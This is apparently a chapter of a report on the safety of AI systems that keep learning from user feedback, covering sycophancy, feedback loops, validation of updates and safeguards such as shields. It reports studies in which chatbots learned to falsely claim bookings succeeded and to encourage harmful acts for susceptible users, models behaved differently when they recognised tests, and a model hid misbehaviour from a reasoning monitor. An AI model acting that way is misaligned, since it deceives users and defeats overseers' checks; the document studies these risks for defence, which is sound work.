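Anthropic's data suggest that people may also approve of conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgments or lead them to act against their values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

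Ratings were also above average when conversations appeared to have led users to adopt false beliefs. They were well below average when users had acted on the model's advice or judgments in ways that went against their values, and users expressed regret in many of those conversations. Feedback therefore seems to reveal harm once users recognise it, which users who have just adopted a false belief have not.

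These ratings came from people who chose to give them, and each covered a whole conversation. They can't show how the same person would have rated a better answer. Severe cases are also rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary ones.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues examined three datasets in which people chose between AI responses. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right, so it would be wrong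 to conclude that people simply prefer flattery.

But when a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to live feedback, because real users vote for the answers they like. The risk therefore depends heavily on who gives the feedback and what they ask about.

Even a weak average preference can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-reward answers. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are sycophantic, but 30% of its top-scoring answers are. Training the model to imitate those top answers pushes the sycophantic share towards 30%, even if sycophantic answers score no better than others on average.

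### Manipulating a susceptible minority

A chatbot can also learn to treat different users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over repeated rounds of positive and negative ratings, with other language models playing the users. The starting model had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all test situations.

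In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from travelling. In a therapy-like setting, some simulated users wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

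Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible.

An A/B test could miss this. Suppose the susceptible 2% of users approve of good advice half the time and of harmful encouragement every time. Giving only them harmful encouragement raises the overall approval rate by 0.02 × 0.5, or one percentage point, and changes nothing for anyone else, so the new version would look like an improvement in the test.

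Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the behaviour. Scores often barely changed after training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. A benchmark is unlikely to detect the behaviour unless its questions contain the cues that trigger it.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in real products. The researchers wrote the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, and nobody knows what share of real users would do the same. They also found similar behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. Their argument requires only a small minority of real users to be susceptible, which Sharma and colleagues' ratings make plausible.

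### Predictions that change the data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. This influence can make a prediction wrong, as when a network operator reroutes traffic to avoid predicted congestion. It can also make a prediction come true. A platform that predicts you will like a video may show it prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it.

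Developers usually deal with changed data by retraining, but each new model may then change the data again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, explain when this process settles. It depends on three quantities:

- sensitivity, or how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit;
- smoothness, or how strongly a shift in the data can change the gradient of the loss;
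- convexity, or how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

Repeated retraining is certain to settle if

sensitivity × smoothness / convexity < 1

The proof compares two models. The data they produce differ by at most the sensitivity times the distance between their parameters. Multiplying that bound by the smoothness limits the difference between the gradients, and then dividing by the convexity limits the distance between the two retrained models. If sensitivity times smoothness divided by convexity is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, and each round multiplies the distance to a single stable model by at most that factor.

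Suppose a code editor predicts how many times a day the average programmer will use a certain library, and promotes the library more when the prediction is higher. Programmers would use it 10 times a day without promotion, and each predicted use adds 0.5 actual uses. After each release, the developer retrains the model to predict the latest average. With squared error as the loss, smoothness and convexity cancel out, so only the sensitivity of 0.5 matters. The table compares this case with a sensitivity of 1.2:

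| Times retrained | Prediction, sensitivity 0.5 | Prediction, sensitivity 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |

In the first case the prediction settles at 20, because a prediction of 20 leads to 20 uses. In the second it keeps rising until something outside the formula stops it, such as the amount of code people can write in a day. Yet each retrained model matches the average in its latest training data, so a developer who checked it only against that data would see nothing wrong.

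A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. In the example, the number of uses settles at 20 whether or not the library is any good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never contradict it. They also point out that a model can reduce its error either by learning to predict people as they are or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

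Like the regret bound for online gradient descent, this condition doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss isn't convex. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that if the loss isn't curved sharply enough, retraining can fail to settle even when the model has very little influence on the data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) constructs a non-convex loss for which not even a random mixture of models comes close to being stable. These are worst-case examples, so they show only that the theory can't rule out runaway feedback in a real product.

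Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to this case, with a guarantee that depends on the cumulative size of the outside changes. Developers may struggle to distinguish these changes from those the model causes. For example, use of the library may rise because the editor promoted it more or because the library improved.

A large social media experiment gives some idea of how much a ranking system affects behaviour. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to see posts in reverse chronological order for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and were less active than people who kept the usual ranking. They also saw more political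 content and more content from untrustworthy sources, while Facebook users saw less uncivil language.

The researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation or knowledge. The ranking had changed the behaviour that a recommender learns from without measurably changing people's political views. The experiment compared two ways of ordering posts and didn't follow a model through repeated retraining, so it can't show whether the feedback loop between model and users would settle. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had temporarily altered its usual ranking during part of the study.

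### Hostile feedback

People may also change their behaviour to mislead a model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats adversarial attacks as a form of performative prediction, because attackers alter their inputs in response to the model. If a model learns from its users, an attack may change later versions and so affect people who had no part in it.

The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within a day because it posted racist and abusive messages. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users who exploited a vulnerability. He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

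It is unclear how much Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users, although people often cite it as proof of the dangers of live learning. Tay posted some of its worst messages because users told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning, but others were not simple repetition. Microsoft never published a full account of how Tay used what people told it, so outsiders can't tell whether its parameters changed or it merely reused stored text.

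Theory gives clearer evidence that false feedback can mislead a learner. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun and colleagues, 2018) proves that an attacker who can alter the rewards a bandit algorithm receives can make standard algorithms choose an inferior option in almost every round. It also proves that the total alteration needed grows only with log T, where T is the number of rounds. Increasing T from 10,000 to a million multiplies log T by only 1.5.

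The attack requires little manipulation because these algorithms explore less as they become more confident, so they rarely retest a false conclusion. The imagined attacker sees every choice and can change any reward. An ordinary user has much less control, so the result is more relevant to someone who has broken into the system that records feedback, or who controls many accounts. EXP3's guarantee doesn't protect against this, because it covers only the recorded losses.

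### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is to remove bad feedback before training. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. They tried several versions of this filter, which often reduced the harm, but none worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy setting, the filter caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline conversations that the filter let through.

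Williams and colleagues also mixed standard safety data into the training. Even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, which could convince a developer that the problem had gone away.

Users rarely react warmly to a refusal, so Meta's model for predicting Love reactions sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues tried filtering out the feedback responsible, but this barely helped here too. They kept the data, including feedback from hostile users, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract its effect. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on Love reactions.

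Developers can also give user feedback less weight. When Han and colleagues reduced the weight from 0.3 to 0.1, the repeated goodbyes disappeared, though "bye" still appeared nearly three times as often as in the baseline. The change also eliminated about two-thirds of the gain in Love reactions. Nobody can calculate the right weight in advance, so the researchers had to train and compare several versions.

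Another option is to train on the judgments of a preference model, a separate model that learns which responses people prefer, instead of on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts that invited the kinds of harmful response they had looked for in real conversations. Choosing the answers the preference model rated highest didn't change the share of harmful responses much. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't correct the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking and rebalancing preference data so that it doesn't reward agreement when the user needs correcting.

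A developer can reduce the influence of hostile users by limiting how much each account counts. Suppose one account submits 500 ratings and 1,000 other accounts submit one each. The first account controls a third of the feedback, but if every account counts only once, its share falls to about 0.1%. Attackers can respond by opening more accounts, and the limit doesn't help when sincere users reward harmful answers.

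Some bandit algorithms tolerate limited false feedback. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris and colleagues (2018) designed one whose regret grows in proportion to the total corruption, without being given that total in advance. The guarantee assumes that the attacker alters each round's rewards before seeing which option the algorithm picks. It applies to choosing among fixed options, not to training a large network.

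After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This might help with harm that people recognise only later, but Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals can be much harder to predict from individual responses. These signals also arrive late. Meta counted new users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after first using the chatbot. A product updated every five hours could go through 38 updates before the first of those signals came in.

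## Why a passed test stops applying

Better feedback makes a bad update less likely, but a developer still has to find out whether the updated model is safe. Validation assumes that the version tested is the version used. After an update, the old result is still some evidence, since an updated model usually behaves much like its predecessor. But the developer needs evidence that the two behave alike in the ways that matter for safety, which is hard to get for rare failures.

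### How many clean trials a low failure rate needs

Suppose a coding assistant may leak a password in at most 1 in 10,000 requests. If its true failure rate is f, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Three hundred trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one trial fails.

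A frozen model needs these trials only once. Composer can have a new release every five hours, which would require about 144,000 trials a day for this one kind of failure. That may be practical when each trial is a one-line code suggestion. If each trial is an hour of work by an agent, the developer would have to run 6,000 agents at once to finish before the next release.

Such a strict test also rejects many good versions. A version that leaks a password only once in 100,000 requests, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

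The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real requests. Thirty questions, each reworded 1,000 times, provide much less evidence than 30,000 different questions. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asks each question in six wordings but counts each question, not each wording, as an independent unit.

### How a small update can hide a large change

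A small KL divergence between the old and new versions of a model suggests that the update changed little overall, but it is weak evidence about rare failures, so it doesn't justify skipping most of this testing.

To see why, divide all possible outputs into failures and everything else. Let f be the old failure rate and f′ the new one. Grouping outputs can never increase the divergence, so KL(new‖old) is at least

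f′ ln( f′/f ) + (1 − f′) ln( (1 − f′)/(1 − f) )

If the whole update measures 0.01 nats, the new failure rate can be no higher than the f′ that makes this expression equal 0.01. For f = 0.0001, that is about 0.0038:

0.0038 × ln 38 + 0.9962 × ln(0.9962/0.9999) ≈ 0.0138 − 0.0037 ≈ 0.01

So an update of only 0.01 nats can raise a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to about 38 in 10,000, and a second update of the same size could raise it to about 153. The same 0.01 nats can move an even split between two outcomes only to about 57% and 43%. The formula weights each outcome by its probability under the new version, so a rare outcome can become many times more common without adding much to the total. Putting the old version first in the formula gives even less protection, because 0.01 nats then allows about 105 failures in 10,000.

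These are worst cases, in which the update's only effect is to produce failures. Most updates also change wording, style and other harmless details, so failures would usually rise far less. But a developer who knows only the total change can't tell how much of it produces failures.

Averaging over requests can hide even more. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is for malware, and an update turns a model that refuses 99.9% of these requests into one that complies with 99.9% of them. The divergence on those requests is about 6.9 nats, but they add only 0.007 nats to the average over all requests.

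A more direct approach is to compare what the two versions do with the same requests. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests, to catch lost abilities, and on a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. It measures the share of requests whose outcome changes:

D = Pr[ g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x) ]

Here g_t(x) is what version t does with request x, such as answering it, refusing it or passing it to a person. A change may be an improvement, so the measure only flags requests for someone to inspect. It also misses cases where both versions answer but the new answer contains a security flaw.

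Random variation can also hide a real change. A rise from 1 to 38 failures in 10,000 might change only 0.37% of outcomes. Kaplan cites an earlier comparison of ChatGPT models in which the same version gave different answers 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when researchers repeated their questions. Kaplan therefore begins by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much apparent drift is noise. When the method finds no change, Kaplan also reports how large a change it could have missed.

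Overall scores can also hide changes. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the total across seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same, although the model had shifted on self-interest and on accepting human oversight. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive releases from four model families and found that attacks on the newer GPT model succeeded 8% more often overall. That figure combined an 18% rise for attacks that included images and a 4% fall for text-only attacks.

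*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check of several Claude models that found faults overall correctness scores didn't show, such as a model writing JavaScript when the task required Python. In one case, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have made an unannounced change. Ordinary variation between answers could also explain a single failure, and repeating the test on the same day would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

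### Approving one update after another

Even a test with a small error rate is likely to pass a bad version if a developer uses it on enough of them. The 30,000-trial test wrongly passes a version with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 about 5% of the time. If a developer submits 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. At one release every five hours, 14 attempts take less than three days. If only one version in ten is this bad, reaching the same risk takes about four weeks.

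A series of changes can also do harm even when every test gives the right answer. In drug research, "bio-creep" is the gradual decline that occurs when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether medical software could decline in the same way under a plan for automatic updates that the US regulator was then considering.

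Researchers simulated software that classifies patients as ill or healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 0.05 and at least one rose.

In the first simulation, each proposed version was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the two measures took turns. Every change was acceptable by itself, but two in a row left both measures 0.0125 lower. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average specificity and sensitivity at the end of 50 runs:

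| What a new version must be acceptable against | Steady decline | Periods of decline and improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0.787 / 0.788 | 0.697 / 0.697 |
| The last approved version | 0.719 / 0.715 | 0.801 / 0.801 |
| The original version | 0.778 / 0.779 | 0.749 / 0.749 |
| Every approved version, with a limit on errors | 0.781 / 0.778 | 0.799 / 0.799 |

In the first simulation, comparing each new version only with the last approved one let about nine changes through, and the software ended up clearly worse than the original. Comparing only with the original prevented that decline, but in the second simulation it allowed much of the progress already made to be lost, because a new version could be much worse than the current one and still beat the original.

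Feng and colleagues propose the rule in the last row. It requires a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, so a series of small losses can't add up unnoticed. It also sets a budget for mistakes. Each test has some chance of approving a bad version, and these chances must sum to at most 0.2 over a recent window, here 15 rounds. A test's share returns to the budget when the test drops out of the window. A second rule, which did about as well in both simulations, also adds to the budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark.

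These settings would be too loose for a product with a release every five hours. Fifteen rounds would take about three days, so a limit of 0.2 expected bad approvals per window would still permit more than 20 a year. Keeping the expected number to 0.2 a year would mean spreading that risk over 1,752 releases. Each release would then need about 91,000 clean trials on the password test instead of 30,000, and a version with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass only 40% of the time.

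The rules also delay good updates. When every proposed update was a large improvement, specificity averaged 0.753 over the run under the error-limiting rule, 0.770 when the software had to match only its last approved version, and 0.790 when every update was approved.

The more serious weakness is that the rules assume fairly stable conditions. In another simulation, the proposals were worse on average but looked better at certain moments. Under the error-limiting rule, both measures averaged 0.687, compared with about 0.71 for the unchanged original. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can't control errors indefinitely without sacrificing much of the benefit of updating. They suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

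Their method also requires knowing which patients were really ill. A hospital can often find this out later, but a coding assistant's developer may never learn about a leak that nobody noticed.

### Testing where a system could go

If a system updates after every interaction and each user has a separate copy, the copies diverge as they learn from different people. A company with 1,000 customers, each with their own copy, would need 30 million clean trials to check every copy against the password limit once. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider full testing after every update infeasible for general-purpose systems of this kind. They propose testing trajectories instead, the paths a system's behaviour can take as it learns.

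Their method uses a sandbox, a controlled environment separate from real users:

1. Evaluators start several copies of the system and give each a long series of interactions. They can write these in advance, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose its own next steps.
2. Each copy learns from feedback as it would in real use.
3. At regular intervals, evaluators switch learning off and test what the copy can do and what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses harmful requests.
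4. They switch learning on again and continue.

The results show which kinds of behaviour the copies develop and how often. Evaluators can also use them to train a monitor that forecasts a system's later behaviour from its current state and upcoming interactions. Pacchiardi and colleagues want these forecasts to include reliable estimates of uncertainty, so that developers know when a system is becoming hard to predict. They expect the sandbox to be most useful for finding harm that develops through ordinary use, and the monitor for detecting an attack in progress.

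This is a proposal, and it includes no results on models that update their weights. The working example it cites predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context, while its weights stay fixed.

The first obstacle is sensitivity to small differences. In a chaotic system such as the weather, two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. If the difference between two copies of a model doubled with each update, it would be about a million times larger after 20 updates. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend a forecast by only three or four updates.

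Not every learning system behaves this way. In the earlier example of an editor that promotes a library, the gap between two predictions halves with each retraining if the sensitivity is 0.5, but grows by a fifth if it is 1.2. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend update rules that bring nearby states closer together, as happens at the lower sensitivity.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several possible end states, which mathematicians call attractors. Every simulated copy might settle into safe behaviour even though some unusual series of inputs would lead to unsafe behaviour. If 300 simulated runs all end safely, the rule of 3/n supports a failure rate below about 1% for similar runs. With 100,000 copies in use, up to about 1,000 could still be unsafe. The simulated runs may also leave out the unusual inputs, which an attacker would look for.

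A single pair of diverging runs can show that a system is sensitive, and a single bad run can reveal another end state, but no number of good runs can rule out either problem. Nobody yet knows how serious either one is for language models. Countdown scores varied widely in Hoy and colleagues' experiments with evolution strategies, which may be a sign of sensitivity, but three runs are too few to distinguish chaos from ordinary noise.

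### Tests that a model learns from or recognises

If evaluators test a live system through the ordinary product, testing more often adds more of their questions to the data the model learns from. Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warns that the model may then learn to pass evaluations instead of becoming safer. For example, it might become cautious with evaluators, who tend to ask formal, systematic questions, while growing more permissive with other users.

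Testing a separate copy with learning switched off, as in the sandbox, prevents the model from learning directly from the test, but selection can still occur. A developer who keeps discarding versions that fail the same test favours those that pass, however they manage to pass. This is how Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs. Fresh questions make a test harder to recognise, but a model may still recognise its general style.

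Current models often recognise when they are being tested, and Anthropic has warned that they may do so more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on the institute's tests of models before release. How test awareness affects behaviour is less clear. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic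 says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

Evidence from other tests is mixed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took it in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and its author calls the results very tentative.

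OpenAI found the opposite pattern. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six models respected warnings they came across while working, in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5% of real cases, depending on the model.

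How the models interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. When their reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, the success rate was 61.3%. When it wrongly identified the purpose as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task, the rate was 22.8%. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompt. Telling the models only that this was an evaluation had no significant effect, but stating the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

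The difference between the two Fable versions may be the most troubling of these findings when a model keeps changing. If the gap between test behaviour and real behaviour changes between versions, a developer can't measure it once and apply the same correction to later versions.

One response is to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, replays past conversations, with identifying details removed and the new version in place of the old one. This also tests the model on requests people really make. But Infobae reports that OpenAI warns a model may still recognise these simulations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. Past conversations also show how users behaved with an earlier version, and a new one may lead them to ask for different things.

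### Checking the mechanism instead of the behaviour

Barez, one of Pacchiardi's co-authors, suggests that evaluators identify the features inside the model that produce refusals, then check after every update whether they still work. Checking, say, 50 features would be much quicker than trying thousands of prompts, and it might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed.

Kaplan's experiments support part of this argument. They used two small open models trained on medical advice, with varying shares of subtly harmful advice. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal readings and the answers changed together as the harmful share rose. In Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, the internal readings also moved steadily, but even when three-quarters of the training data was harmful, the answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. They changed visibly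 only when the harmful share reached 90%.

With reasoning off, the same Qwen model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A model that had already drifted would have passed an ordinary test with reasoning on, and the problem could have appeared later when an operator turned reasoning off to save money. Kaplan recommends testing safety with reasoning both on and off, which developers can do now without internal monitoring.

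Evidence that monitoring can give early warning of drift is mixed. Nghiem and colleagues, who developed the monitoring tool that Kaplan used, found that it distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, including on kinds of data they hadn't used to build it. But in their tests, it detected significant drift at about the same point in training as the drift became detectable in the model's answers.

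Barez acknowledges that the tools for his proposal don't exist yet. Current methods describe the features of a fixed model, and developers would need to follow those features through millions of updates. This is hard because the signals can change during training, as they did in *RefusalGuard*. A monitor that watched only the original signals couldn't easily distinguish a model that had stopped refusing from one that now produced refusals in another way. Such checks also require access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack for commercial models.

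Using the monitor in training could make it less reliable. Kaplan cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which one model checked another's written reasoning, and training penalised the model being checked whenever the checker detected misbehaviour. That model kept misbehaving but wrote reasoning that looked innocent. The same could happen with a monitor that reads internal features, so a developer who wants to rely on one has good reason to keep its readings out of the reward.

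## Limiting, checking and reversing updates

Besides testing updates, developers can limit what a system tries while it learns, reject updates that lack strong evidence, and prepare to contain or reverse an update that proves harmful. Some of these safeguards come with mathematical proofs, but the proofs rest on assumptions that a live product may not meet. Most of the safeguards also slow learning.

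### Exploring within a budget

A bandit algorithm has to try options that may be worse than the current one. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Ordinary bandit algorithms explore heavily at first, so they could break this limit early on. A conservative bandit treats the existing website as a baseline and must satisfy

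μ(a_1) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ_0 · t, for every round t

where μ(a) is the expected reward of option a, μ_0 is the baseline's expected reward, and α is the share of reward the learner may give up, here 0.1.

The gap between the two sides is the learner's budget. Suppose programmers accept 40% of the suggestions from a code editor's current model, and each acceptance gives a reward of 1. With α = 0.1, the learner must average at least 0.36 per round, so each use of the current model adds 0.04 to the budget. An untried model might get no reward, so using it once could reduce the budget by 0.36. The learner must therefore use the current model nine times before trying the new one. Once there is enough data to be confident that the new model averages at least 0.36, further trials no longer reduce the budget.

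Wu and colleagues' algorithm picks the option that could plausibly be the best, then calculates the lowest plausible budget that would be left after trying it. If that figure is negative, the algorithm uses the baseline instead. The constraint then holds in every round with a probability the developer chooses, such as 95%. This safeguard adds regret, and the added amount roughly doubles when α is halved.

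This proof assumes that each option's average reward stays fixed. Wu and colleagues also give a version for rewards that an adversary chooses, but the extra regret is larger and the baseline's reward must still be constant.

A budget built up over many rounds can also permit a long run of failures. After a million rounds with the current model, the budget would be 40,000, enough for about 111,000 rounds of complete failure. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) prevents this with a stricter rule that the reward in each round must reach the required share of the baseline's. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) keeps the running total but counts the reward received instead of its expected value. Like regret bounds, all these rules don't account for harm that the reward leaves out.

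In reinforcement learning, returning to the baseline policy may not rebuild the budget immediately, as *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. If a coding agent has already made a program's code messy, the old policy has to start from that code and may earn less reward than usual until it has cleaned it up.

Evolutionary search can protect a proven version more simply. A one-parent, one-child search keeps the parent until a child beats it, and can reject any child that breaks a constraint. The surviving version's score never falls if scores are exact, but noise can let a worse child replace its parent. Evolution strategies for large networks don't keep the parent in this way, so the developer would have to compare each new model with its predecessor before accepting it.

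### Constraints and shields

A constrained Markov decision process gives each action a cost c as well as a reward. The learner maximises its expected return while keeping the expected total cost below a limit d:

E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] ≤ d

A common training method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, and raises λ whenever the cost exceeds the limit. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) note in *SafeAdapt* that several leading methods satisfy the constraint only approximately during training. These methods also handle one task at a time, so they don't ensure that a policy still meets its old constraint after adapting to a new task. The limit applies to the average cost, so if a leak has a cost of 1 and the limit d is 0.01, a policy that leaks a password in one session out of 100 meets the constraint, ignoring discounting.

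A shield is stricter, because it blocks or replaces individual actions before they take effect. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates shields in small grid worlds. In one, an agent has to reach a goal without touching lava, and it has a 10% chance of sliding north or south on slippery squares. The software builds a model of the grid and calculates how likely each action on each square is to end in lava. The shield uses these risks to decide which actions to allow, so the agent doesn't have to touch lava to learn to avoid it.

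Shields suit systems that keep updating because they work with any policy. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, explain that a classical shield keeps a system that starts in a safe state from ever reaching a bad one, provided the model of the system's surroundings is correct. The shield also never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Updating the policy doesn't invalidate the safety guarantee.

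When some risk is unavoidable, no shield can both guarantee safety and allow every safe policy. Suppose an agent is equally likely to get task A or task B, and on each it can take a safe action or one that is certain to fail. If the failure limit is 50%, a policy that fails only on A meets it, and so does one that fails only on B. But a shield has information only about the task the agent actually got, so it cannot allow both policies without also allowing one that fails on both tasks, and therefore every time. Heck and colleagues designed shields that keep the safety guarantee but block some safe policies. Making these shields less restrictive can require large records of past behaviour.

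A shield's model of the environment also has to be correct. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises existing shields for treating this model as fixed and correct. Its own shield checks for broken assumptions while the system runs and rewrites its rules accordingly, but it can do this only after an assumption has failed.

Anisimov and colleagues add that a shield can hide the fact that a policy has stopped behaving safely. If a shield blocks 50 actions a day before an update and 5,000 afterwards, users may notice no difference, even though the system would now be far more dangerous without the shield. Developers should therefore track how often a shield intervenes.

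### Accepting a new policy only on strong evidence

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use past data to decide whether a new policy is good enough to replace the old one:

1. Run the current policy and record every action, its probability and the rewards.
2. Set aside four-fifths of the runs for a final test.
3. Use the rest to find one promising candidate. Thomas and colleagues searched with CMA-ES, the evolutionary method that learns the shape of its search.
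4. Estimate from the test runs how the candidate would have performed, and calculate a lower bound on its true average return, for example with 95% confidence.
5. Accept the candidate if the bound reaches a floor that the developer has set. Otherwise keep the current policy.

Only one candidate takes the final test each time, because testing many would give a bad one more chances to pass by luck.

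Step 4 estimates the candidate's return without running it. It weights each recorded run by how much more likely the candidate is than the old policy to take the same actions. If the old policy took an action with probability 0.5 and the candidate would take it with probability 0.8, a run with that single action gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. For longer runs, the method multiplies the ratios. If a run has 200 actions and each is 1.2 times as likely under the candidate, its weight is 1.2²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10¹⁵. A few such runs would dominate the estimate, and the lower bound would be too low to be useful. The method is therefore better suited to short interactions, such as Tab's suggestions, than to an agent that works for hours.

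Thomas and colleagues tested it on a maze, a simulated car climbing a hill, and advertising with data from a large company. In the car task, the strictest way of calculating the bound needed 900 recorded runs to find an improvement. An approximate method based on resampling the data could find one with as few as 50. Fewer than 0.6% of accepted policies in the car task were worse than the floor, compared with an allowed 5%. In the other two tasks, none were.

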